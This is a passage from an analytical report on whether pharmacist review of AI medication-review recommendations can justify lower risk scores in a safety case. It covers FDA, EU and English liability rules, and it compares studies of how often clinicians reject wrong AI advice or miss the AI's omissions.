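The lower score is right only if somebody sees every recommendation before anyone acts on it. A maker can build software that leaves a prescription unchanged until a named clinician approves the change, and the audit trail can show whether this happened. It should also show whether staff approved changes in bulk or opened the record first. Seeing every recommendation does not protect against errors of omission, such as the missed folic acid. That hazard needs its own entry and a different control, such as a full review by a pharmacist who does not treat the AI's list as complete.

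The reviewer also needs the information, skill and time to recognise a mistake. For the verapamil patient, the reviewer probably needed a hospital letter. A safety case could support the assumption that reviewers have all three with a test of whether pharmacists can find such letters from the review screen, a record of their training, and observed review times on ordinary working days. A job title is weaker evidence, since a third of the pharmacists whom Agwunobi and colleagues surveyed did not always check such letters.

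It is harder to establish that the AI and the pharmacist fail independently. Suppose the AI recommends stopping a needed drug in 2% of reviews, and pharmacists working alone fail to see the need for such a drug 10% of the time. If the two failures were unrelated, 0.2% of patients would lose a drug they needed. But a pharmacist who has just read a plausible reason for stopping the drug may overlook the need for it half the time, which raises the figure to 1%. Their failures can also coincide without any persuasion when they rely on the same evidence. If neither the AI nor the pharmacist has the hospital letter, they will tend to fail on the same patients.

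A maker therefore cannot take the error rates of the AI and of unaided pharmacists from two separate studies and multiply them. It needs to know how often pharmacists miss an error after the AI has made it. To find out, it can give comparable groups of pharmacists the same cases, with and without the AI's answer. Or it can have pharmacists record a judgement before they see the AI's answer, then check whether the answer changes their judgement for the worse.

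Finally, the catch rate has to hold in routine use. Pharmacists in a trial know that someone is watching, and they may expect errors. After six months of almost no errors, they may check less carefully. A new version of the model could also make mistakes that staff haven't learned to look for. One measurement before launch can't rule out these problems, so a safety case needs a plan to repeat it in service, for example by planting known errors among real recommendations. It also needs a threshold at which the practice would stop using the system.

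### Where checking falls among risk controls

Makers of medical devices also follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which ranks controls by preference. The maker should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and only then provide safety information and, where appropriate, training. Information comes last because it works only if the user reads it, remembers it and acts on it.

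For the sample hazard, a safe design might require the AI to find the reason for a prescription before recommending that anyone stop the drug. If the record gave no reason, the AI would ask the clinician to find out. A protective measure might lock the prescription until a prescriber approves the change. The information could include a warning that the AI has not read any hospital letters.

Human checking doesn't fit neatly into this order because it has two parts. The lock is a protective measure, and the maker can test it. The judgement behind the approval depends mostly on instructions, training and working conditions, so it ranks nearer the bottom. A safety case is wrong to treat proof that the lock works as evidence of sound judgement, since the pharmacist who approved the verapamil advice without checking it would also have satisfied the lock.

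The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a related reason for caution in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency accepts the ISO definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. But it considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine, and notes that developers can't anticipate many of them until they have simulated and observed use. It therefore treats severity as the more meaningful guide to whether a maker must design out or reduce the harm. Approving bad advice is arguably a use error. If so, the sample entry gets its lower score entirely from probability, which the FDA considers the less meaningful guide.

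A buyer may not be able to tell that this has happened. Shahidipour points out that makers don't have to share their ISO 14971 documents, although they must disclose the remaining risks. A practice that buys a standalone device could therefore learn the remaining risk without learning how much of the risk reduction depends on its own pharmacists.

### How American law uses review

In the United States, clinician review can take software out of device regulation altogether. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts, Congress created the exemption in 2016. The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. It is non-binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law. To escape regulation, software must meet four criteria:

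1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An AI that reads diagnoses, prescriptions and individual test results could plausibly meet the first two criteria. Whether it meets the third may depend on how it words its recommendations. The FDA excludes software that issues a specific directive or replaces the professional's judgement. However, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a tool that recommends one antibiotic for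 a doctor to consider.

The verapamil case is hard to classify under this distinction. The agency lists warnings about conflicts between a drug and a disease as outside device regulation, such as a notice that a patient with asthma should not receive certain beta-blockers. A notice that verapamil is unsuitable in heart failure looks much the same. "Stop verapamil immediately" reads more like a directive, and it was not the only appropriate option, because a clinician could first have found out what the drug was for. Normand and colleagues told their system to prefer firm proposals like this. A maker who did the same in an American product could lose the exemption.

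Under the fourth criterion, the FDA does not accept software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA links this to automation bias, which in its view grows when a situation requires urgent action. One of its examples, which remains a device, is software that assesses the likelihood of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug, and indicates when to give the antidote.

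Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The agency's examples mostly involve patients who may deteriorate soon, so a routine medication review would probably not qualify, even if the pharmacist had 15 minutes for 12 drugs. But a tight appointment schedule could prevent proper review just as much as a patient's urgent condition could. In its examples of exempt software, the agency deals with this by assuming that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training".

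To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how they developed and validated it, and show how its logic applies to the patient. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data. In the verapamil case, a note that the AI had not established the reason for the prescription would have directed the pharmacist to the right question.

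The agency takes these disclosures seriously. In one example, a maker trained software on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The agency still classifies the software as a device, partly because the maker doesn't disclose enough about the inputs or the variables that influenced each recommendation.

The exemption criterion concerns what the maker intends the professional to be able to do. The agency notes that some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A well-documented AI reviewer could therefore qualify even if busy pharmacists approved nearly everything it proposed. The agency's account of automation bias also includes omissions, but disclosing the basis for a recommendation does little about them, because a missing recommendation has no basis to inspect.

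### Article 14 in Europe

The European Union requires human oversight in addition to other regulation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. AI medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. This probably includes most software that recommends changes to treatment.

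The obligation applies to these devices from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date by a year, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules could change again, because the European Commission has proposed making medical device law the main framework for such products, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

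Article 14 does not bind English practices, but it will affect makers who sell in both markets. It is more demanding than the American exemption because the device stays regulated and the maker has to address automation bias directly. But the test is still whether people *can* override the system, so a maker could give pharmacists a clear override button and a training module on automation bias without knowing how many wrong recommendations the pharmacists stop.

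### Who takes the blame

Tom Lawton, an NHS specialist in clinical AI, and his colleagues think this reliance on the clinician may do more to allocate blame than to protect patients. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), they compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Lawton's declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink". The clinician must accept the AI's recommendation or replace it with their own decision. NHS guidance gives the final decision to a healthcare professional and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Yet the clinician had no part in designing the AI and may not know its weaknesses.

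English law makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. Lawton and colleagues explain that a patient who sues the developer has to identify and prove a defect in the software, which is difficult and expensive. Software may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 unless it comes with hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the employer usually pays, but the employer is liable only if the clinician is found to be at fault. A clinician who loses can seek a contribution from the developer, unless the developer's contract excludes it.

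Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, is concerned that a doctor who overrides good AI advice could be accused of negligence, while one who follows bad advice becomes the obvious target for damages. Lawton and colleagues predict that some clinicians may respond by switching the system off. Their patients would then lose whatever benefit it offered.

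The usual reply is that somebody has to make the decision. A commentator in The Hospitalist argues that clinicians who use AI are "still accountable for making the ultimate decision". There are good reasons for this. The patient needs a person who can explain the change, hear objections and reverse it. If the maker, the practice and the pharmacist shared responsibility equally, each might leave the checking to the others. Fear of blame might also have prompted the hurried pharmacist to look for the hospital letter, although she would have had no more time to read it.

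Lawton and colleagues accept that a clinician should decide, and all of their alternative designs keep that arrangement. In one, the AI predicts the results of each treatment option but makes no recommendation, so the clinician and patient have to compare the options themselves. For verapamil, the AI would set out what might happen to the woman's heart rate if she stopped taking it and to her heart failure if she continued. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians could more comfortably accept liability for a decision in which they had "genuine understanding and agency".

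The remaining disagreement is about how much it reduces risk to make a named clinician responsible for the decision. Naming a clinician gives the patient someone to hold responsible and may encourage more careful checking, but neither effect justifies lowering the likelihood in the hazard log from medium to very low. To justify that, the maker or the practice needs evidence of how many wrong recommendations its reviewers stop.

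## How often clinicians reject wrong advice and follow right advice

In experiments on related tasks, clinicians have rejected between about 20% and about 90% of wrong advice, depending on the task and who was checking. They did much better when they could check the advice at a glance, and experience helped. Part of the range comes from researchers using different denominators. Some divide by all the wrong advice, while others count only clinicians who already knew the answer, or every decision in the study. None of these experiments had a pharmacist review a patient's full list of medicines alongside an AI's recommendations, so none measured the catch rate needed for a safety case.

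A catch rate can also mislead on its own. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch 100% of the wrong ones, but patients would get no benefit from the AI. How often clinicians follow correct advice therefore matters too, and several of the experiments measured both rates.

### Drug alerts in 2017

An experiment from before the chatbot era comes closest in form to the verapamil case. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, including one that was dangerous for that patient and that the students were supposed to leave out. A clinical pharmacist rated prescribing the dangerous medicine as a potentially lethal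 mistake for one patient, serious for five and significant for three.

The system gave no alerts for three patients and correctly warned about the dangerous medicine for another three. For the rest, it did not warn about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong. They were told to double-check in a standard drug reference, which they could open from the alert, and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

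Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% (from 320 to 132), and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6% (from 320 to 597). These percentages are changes in the total number of errors, not catch rates. Students in the experiment followed the false alarm and withheld the safe medicine in 229 of 356 scenarios. They therefore rejected 35.7% of the wrong advice, which is nearly the same measure as a catch rate. With no alerts, they withheld the safe medicine only 7.4% of the time.

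Students also did worse when alerts failed to flag a dangerous medicine than when they had no alerts at all. They overlooked the medicine in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, and in 77.8% when alerts were switched on but gave no warning about it. A safety case that used the unaided figure would assume that students catch about half of the errors the system misses, when they caught fewer than a quarter.

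Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no difference, which surprised Lyell and colleagues. The students missed so many errors on the short lists that the long ones may not have been much harder.

An experienced pharmacist should do better than these students, who were 24 on average, mostly rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and knew that no real patient would suffer. But the students' job was easier in one respect, because the drug reference would have exposed the false alarms, whereas looking up the pharmacist's warning about verapamil would have confirmed it. The system was also wrong in half of the scenarios where it was switched on. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on automation when it was highly accurate, so a system that rarely errs might get even less scrutiny.

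### Physicians offered a wrong diagnosis

Language models explain their recommendations in fluent prose, and clinicians may respond to them differently than to pop-up alerts. Qazi and colleagues studied physicians' responses to a language model's advice in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases.

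Physicians offered the flawed version scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

The fall in average score doesn't measure how often physicians rejected wrong advice, and it probably understates how often that advice misled them. If the scores average over all six cases, as they appear to, the three cases with sound advice dilute the effect, and the first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. The rest had no wrong advice to reject, so the physicians who did read it must have done worse than their group's average suggests.

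Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. The trial can't rule that out. No group received the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague or a textbook, so we can't tell whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the physicians with the flawed version missed, rather than harm it did. Automation bias also involves too little checking, and the scores cover only the physicians' conclusions, not how they reached them.

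This dispute matters more for the remedy than for residual harm. A patient who gets the wrong treatment is harmed whether the reviewer trusts machines too much or would have believed a textbook as well. Teaching physicians about machines might help if they trust machines too much, but if they tend to believe any plausible claim that they can't easily check, they need an easier way to check it. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the drop, which slightly favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although without an untrained group for comparison, nobody knows how much larger the drop would otherwise have been.

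*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse still. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

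### Physicians who answered first

The most detailed recent evidence is from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. The version they tested on physicians ran on Llama-4 Scout, a freely downloadable model. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

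Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Among physicians who had been right when CORA was wrong, 64.6% kept their answer. That sounds like a catch rate of about two-thirds, but it leaves out every physician who was wrong to begin with. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473, of which 467 stayed right | 48, of which 31 stayed right |
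| Physician wrong at first | 171, of which 110 became right | 44, of which none became right |

CORA gave wrong advice in 92 cases, and the physician reached the right answer in 31 of them (33.7%). In some of the other 61, the physician may have rejected CORA's answer but chosen a different wrong one. That would not have helped the patient, so how often physicians reached the right answer matters more to patients than how often they rejected wrong advice.

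The table also suggests that the AI and its reviewer do not fail independently. Before seeing CORA's answer, physicians were right 73% of the time on questions that CORA got right and only 52% of the time on those it got wrong. CORA's answers could not yet have influenced them, so the same questions were probably hard for both.

When physicians judged that no cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, 23 of 25 (92.0%) kept their own right answer, compared with only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they judged that at least one passage did. The groups are so small that one physician changes either rate by about four percentage points, and the study's margin of error for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

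It is less clear that the citations caused physicians to change their minds. Chanda and colleagues relied on ratings of the citations that physicians gave after seeing CORA's answer and just before making their final choice. They did not vary citation quality experimentally. A physician who had already begun to doubt her own answer might read an ambiguous passage as support for CORA's, so her rating and her change of mind would partly reflect the same judgement. Chanda and colleagues call their estimates imprecise and observational, and propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

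If the effect is real, the verapamil advice is one of the well-supported errors, because a citation to the product information would have been genuine and relevant. The physicians in this study also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage that a hurried pharmacist might not have.

### What the pathologists' 7% means

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. The study doesn't show that specialists caught the other 93% of errors.

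Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, a specialist whose first estimate had been right gave a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

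The 560 assessments include every one for which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Suppose the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the 25% threshold for four of the 20 images, giving 112 chances to be misled. If the specialists had first been right in 80 of those, 38 changes would mean that they abandoned a right answer almost half the time, and the published rate would still be 7%. The AI may also not have caused all 38 changes. A specialist's estimate close to 25% could have crossed that threshold by chance, and nobody repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

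At the threshold that matters for the DNA test, correct AI advice moved a specialist from wrong to right 29 times, but harmful changes were more common. The AI still brought the average estimate closer to the truth, so a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have considered it an improvement.

The specialists had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful changes occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without it. But the specialists relied more on the AI under the countdown, and when it misled them, their estimates were further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without the countdown. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown poorly reproduces the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

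### Pharmacists checking medicines

Pharmacists have done better than most of the physicians, but on easier tasks. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 American pharmacists, who compared a photograph of the tablets in a filled bottle with a reference photograph of the correct drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist did this 100 times alone and 100 times with an AI whose accuracy the researchers had lowered from 98% to 79%. Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's assessment of whether features such as colour and shape matched. The others also saw a chart of how certain the AI was.

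When the AI approved a bottle that contained the wrong drug, pharmacists rejected it 76.7% of the time without the chart showing the AI's uncertainty and 83.3% with it. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the uncertainty protects against bad advice, but the evidence is thin. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each percentage comes from 30 decisions, and the groups differ by only two correct rejections (25 against 23). Pharmacists working alone rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles, though from a different set of photographs, so it isn't clear that the AI's wrong approvals made pharmacists any worse at catching errors.

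There is more data on false alarms, because the AI rejected 16 correctly filled bottles per pharmacist. Pharmacists overruled these rejections 81.2% of the time without the chart and 86.2% with it. Without the AI, they accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles, so the false alarms made them worse at recognizing correct fills.

These rates are probably high in large part because the task was simple. Both photographs were on the screen, and a decision took less than ten seconds on average. Some errors in a medication review can also be spotted from information already in view, such as a dose above the stated maximum, but finding others requires a document that the pharmacist has to think of looking for.

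In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, an AI checked 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital and flagged 77. Senior pharmacists had judged the prescriptions without seeing the AI's output, and by their judgments 62 of the flags were justified and 15 were mistaken. Two junior pharmacists then reviewed the flags, rejecting 10 of the 15 mistaken ones and accepting the other 5.

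The pharmacists caught 67% of the false alarms, which were the model's own mistakes rather than errors planted by researchers. But with only 15 false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. Only two pharmacists did the checking, and each had no more than two years' experience. The prescriptions contained about two drugs on average, and the AI had no information about the patients' earlier medicines, allergies or kidney function. No prescription in the sample had a confirmed contraindication or a significant interaction, so none resembled verapamil in heart failure. Because the review was retrospective, accepting a false alarm did not change anyone's treatment.

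The AI also halved the average time per prescription, from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. The published times don't separate out the prescriptions with the five false alarms that pharmacists accepted, so we can't tell whether they rushed those reviews.

### Correct advice that clinicians turn down

The dermatology physicians often rejected correct advice. In 171 decisions, they were wrong at first and CORA was right. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these (64.3%) and kept a wrong answer in the other 61. In six more decisions, the physician initially agreed with CORA on the right answer, then switched to a wrong one.

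The physicians were right 608 times out of 736. They would have been right 644 times if they had accepted every AI answer. They corrected 31 wrong answers but rejected 67 right ones.

That isn't a good argument for removing the reviewer from a medication review, because an exam counts every mistake equally, while wrongly stopping a drug that prevents strokes can do far more damage than failing to stop a vitamin tablet. Review could lose more right answers than it gains and still reduce harm, if the wrong advice it stops is the dangerous kind. It could also increase harm, if the advice that clinicians ignore would have prevented a stroke. Chanda and colleagues did not grade the severity of the errors, so their results don't show which is more likely.

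The physicians were also not very good at telling right advice from wrong once they thought a citation supported it. They switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and abandoned their own answer 65.2% of the time when CORA was wrong and they had been right. When they saw no supporting citation, the rates were 34.0% and 8.0%, so they rejected nearly all of the unsupported wrong advice but also about two-thirds of the unsupported right advice. A practice that told its pharmacists to reject anything without a convincing source might get a similar result.

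Wu and colleagues found a related problem with a stronger model and open-ended questions. Alongside the NOHARM benchmark, they ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of its cases. For two cases the physicians could use only conventional resources such as internet search and reference works, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

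The chat transcripts help explain why. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice. The scoring penalised inappropriate actions, so adding more actions did not automatically raise the score. Physicians who used the chat sent only 1.8 messages per case on average, and some who had access never used it.

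A physician may leave out a suggestion because they disagreed with it, did not read that far, or thought it too obvious to write down. The last reason is quite likely for advice about follow-up, which the benchmark scores strictly. In a medication review, actual rejections would be easier to identify if the software made the pharmacist accept or decline each recommendation separately.

Alert systems already record how often clinicians override them, but an override rate is hard to interpret without knowing which alerts were right. The junior pharmacists in the Chinese hospital overrode 11 of the AI's 77 alerts, or 14%. Ten of those overrides were correct, and the other let a problem prescription through. Lyell and colleagues' students, by contrast, mistakenly overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios.

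The students often gave as their reason that the patient needed the medicine for a particular condition or already took it regularly. But knowing what a drug is for isn't enough to decide whether a patient should keep taking it, because there can be a stronger reason to stop.

Both override rates come from experiments, and a working pharmacist would probably see a larger share of false alarms. Nearly three in ten prescriptions in the Chinese sample had a problem, and about 80% of the AI's alerts were justified. The researchers calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions had a problem, about 35% of the same AI's alerts would be justified. Pharmacists who see about two false alarms for every justified alert may start to dismiss all alerts.

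False alarms can also reduce trust. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 pharmacists do the bottle-checking task and rate their trust in the AI after every decision. Trust fell most when the AI wrongly objected to a bottle the pharmacist had already approved, but only by about two points more on a 100-point scale than when the same wrong advice was shown at the start. Kim and colleagues measured trust rather than errors caught, so their results don't show whether these pharmacists went on to ignore good advice.

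### The results side by side

The percentages below don't all measure the same thing, and the differences in what researchers counted are as important as the numbers.

| Study | Who did what | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students, simulated prescribing | Rejected 35.7% of false alarms (127 of 356) | Overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios |
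| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians, six written cases | Scored 14 points lower when offered flawed advice | No separate rate |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists, mammograms | Still right 19.8% to 45.5% of the time, depending on experience | Right about 80% of the time |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians, multiple-choice dermatology | Kept a right answer in 64.6% of cases (31 of 48); ended up right in 33.7% of all cases with wrong advice (31 of 92) | Adopted it in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong (110 of 171) |
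| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology specialists, tissue images | Changed from right to wrong in 7% of all assessments (38 of 560) | Changed from wrong to right in 5% of all assessments (29 of 560) |
| Lester and colleagues | 30 pharmacists, photographs of tablets | Overruled wrong approvals 76.7% or 83.3% of the time, and false alarms 81.2% or 86.2% | Followed correct warnings 91.8% or 96.1% of the time |
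| *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* | 2 pharmacists, 213 real prescriptions | Dismissed 67% of false alarms (10 of 15) | Accepted 98% of justified alerts (61 of 62) |
| Wu and colleagues | 101 physicians, written management plans | No separate rate | Often left appropriate suggestions out |

There are several reasons not to copy any of these rates into a hazard log for medication review. Most of the clinicians worked from a written case or an image that contained the relevant information and had a known right answer. A pharmacist reviewing real medicines has to notice that information is missing before she can look for it. She can also do things other than accept or reject the advice, such as ring the specialist team, which a multiple-choice test cannot score.

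Three of the studies, by Lyell, Qazi, Dratsch and their colleagues, used planted errors. These may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes naturally, and it is difficult to know which without testing both. Errors were also frequent in most of these experiments, which is more realistic than it may seem, given that the AI in the NHS study produced a flawed output for about half of its patients. But newer models should make fewer mistakes, and pharmacists may check their output less closely as a result.

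Much of the evidence is about diagnosis, where each case has one answer, but a medication review usually produces several proposals for the same patient. For 57 of the patients in the NHS study, the AI listed both real problems and mistaken ones. A pharmacist might accept a whole list because the first two items were good, or distrust all of it because the first was obviously wrong. None of the experiments in the table tested whether this happens.

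The closest figure from live care comes from the Nairobi clinics, where clinicians kept 48 of 115 harmful recommendations (42%) entirely out of their final notes. These were general consultations, not medication reviews, but they involved real patients and real AI mistakes. A practice that had to estimate today what share of AI errors its clinicians would catch could defend a figure between one-third and two-thirds if the errors take some work to check. It would struggle to defend 90%, because the only result that high comes from 25 decisions by physicians who already had the right answer and saw nothing to support the AI's.

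## Which errors review tends to miss

Two practices could each catch two-thirds of the AI's wrong recommendations and still leave very different amounts of harm, depending on which errors they miss. Patients will hardly notice if most of the missed errors are mistaken queries about tablet strengths, but some patients will end up in hospital if the errors resemble the verapamil advice.

No published study appears to have measured which kinds of wrong medication advice pharmacists miss. However, Normand and colleagues describe the AI's failures in enough detail to infer what a reviewer would need to know to notice each kind, and experiments on other checking tasks show what checkers tend to miss. Reviewers will probably catch most plain factual mistakes. They are more likely to miss problems the AI never raised and advice that is wrong because of information that isn't on the screen.

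### Five types of failure

Normand and colleagues sorted the 178 failures by cause:

| Type of failure | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | A patient took methotrexate for a rheumatic disease alongside naproxen, a painkiller that can interact with it. The AI recommended withholding the methotrexate without consulting the specialist, which could have caused a relapse. |
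| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had come off four heart drugs nine months earlier. The AI recommended restarting all four. |
| Misunderstanding how the NHS delivers care | 30 | A 56-year-old woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril. The AI called the smaller one a duplicate and recommended stopping it, but no single tablet provides her intended dose of 3.75 mg. |
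| Factual error | 25 | Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, an angina drug. In three separate cases, the AI described it as containing clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid. |
| Unsafe sequence of steps | 23 | A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment and constipation took amitriptyline, which can worsen both. The AI recommended stopping it immediately, when she needed to taper it over several weeks. |

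Of the 178 errors, 25 were factual. Normand and colleagues class the other 153 (86%) as failures of contextual reasoning, in which the AI misjudged how its knowledge applied to the patient. Better instructions may not be enough to fix these failures. The researchers had already told the model that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose, and that it should consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care, but it still made mistakes about both.

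The counts, like the harm grades, leave out errors that only a hospital letter would reveal, so the true share of contextual errors may be higher than 86%.

### What a reviewer would need to notice

Normand and colleagues did not test reviewers, so what follows is reasoning from their cases, not a finding.

A pharmacist needs only drug knowledge to reject the claims about Monomil XL, and one who didn't recognise the brand could look it up in a minute. Some factual errors are more plausible. The AI objected to a 49-year-old man taking 30 mg of citalopram because it claimed the limit for people over 45 was 20 mg. The maximum for him was 40 mg, but a pharmacist in a hurry might assume that the AI had looked up the limit.

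The ramipril error should also be easy to catch for anyone who works in English general practice. A harder case of the same type involved a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes whose GP record listed no insulin. The AI recommended starting insulin urgently. She must already have been receiving it, probably through a hospital-supplied pump, and a second supply could have caused dangerously low blood sugar. A pharmacist who had not seen this arrangement before would need to phone her to find out.

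Catching the error in the amitriptyline advice requires only drug knowledge, but the pharmacist has to apply that knowledge to the word "immediately". Normand and colleagues agree that the woman should eventually stop taking the drug, so a reviewer who asks only whether she should be taking it will say no and approve the advice.

The reviewer needs to know what the 80-year-old woman wants from treatment. A guideline would tend to support the AI's recommendation. Since all four drugs had stopped, somebody may have stopped them deliberately, but only a note, her GP or the woman herself could confirm this. For the methotrexate advice, the reviewer needs to talk to the rheumatologist.

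Suspecting an error can take much less information than establishing whether there is one. The clinician in the study spotted all of these failures without reading free-text notes or phoning anyone. This is encouraging because it means an experienced reader can often tell from the coded record that something needs checking. But a pharmacist in a busy clinic may spot fewer errors than a specialist who was looking for them.

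### Reading the summary instead of the record

The AI in the NHS study wrote a summary of each patient along with its advice. Clinicians would probably welcome this because reviews take a long time to prepare, but a reviewer who reads only the summary is checking the AI's advice against facts the AI selected.

In one published case, a 95-year-old man had active prescriptions for ramipril and quinapril, two drugs of the same class. The AI warned that taking both carried a high risk of low blood pressure and kidney injury. A note in the record explained that he was to take ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock. The AI had the same record as the clinician, so it presumably had this note but did not use it. If its summary listed both drugs and left out the note, the warning would look correct to a reviewer who read only the summary.

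Evidence on how often reviewers read only the summary comes from outside medicine. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* describes a study of judges who were supposed to read each case file, reach their own conclusion and compare it with an AI's. Under time pressure, they often followed the AI without reading the file separately. Pharmacists may be more careful because they also speak to the patient, but if they start from the AI's list, they may never discuss what it left out.

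### Omissions leave nothing to check

Omissions are harder for a pharmacist to catch than wrong recommendations, because there is no statement to question. For a 70-year-old man on weekly methotrexate injections, the AI correctly warned that verapamil was unsuitable given his heart failure, but did not mention that he had no current prescription for folic acid. A pharmacist who confirmed the verapamil warning would have done something useful, but might well have considered the review finished without noticing the missing folic acid.

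In the NHS study, the AI's lists for 28 patients were correct but incomplete, and even careful checking of each listed item would not have revealed what was missing. Omissions probably affected more patients than those 28, since the AI identified about 57% of the issues on average when the researchers used an automated scorer to compare repeated runs with the clinician's findings. The table of failure types sorts failures by cause, so it doesn't show how many were omissions. For example, it lists the missing folic acid under overconfidence.

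Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Students in Lyell and colleagues' study overlooked more dangerous medicines when the alert system gave no alert than when they had no alert system. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

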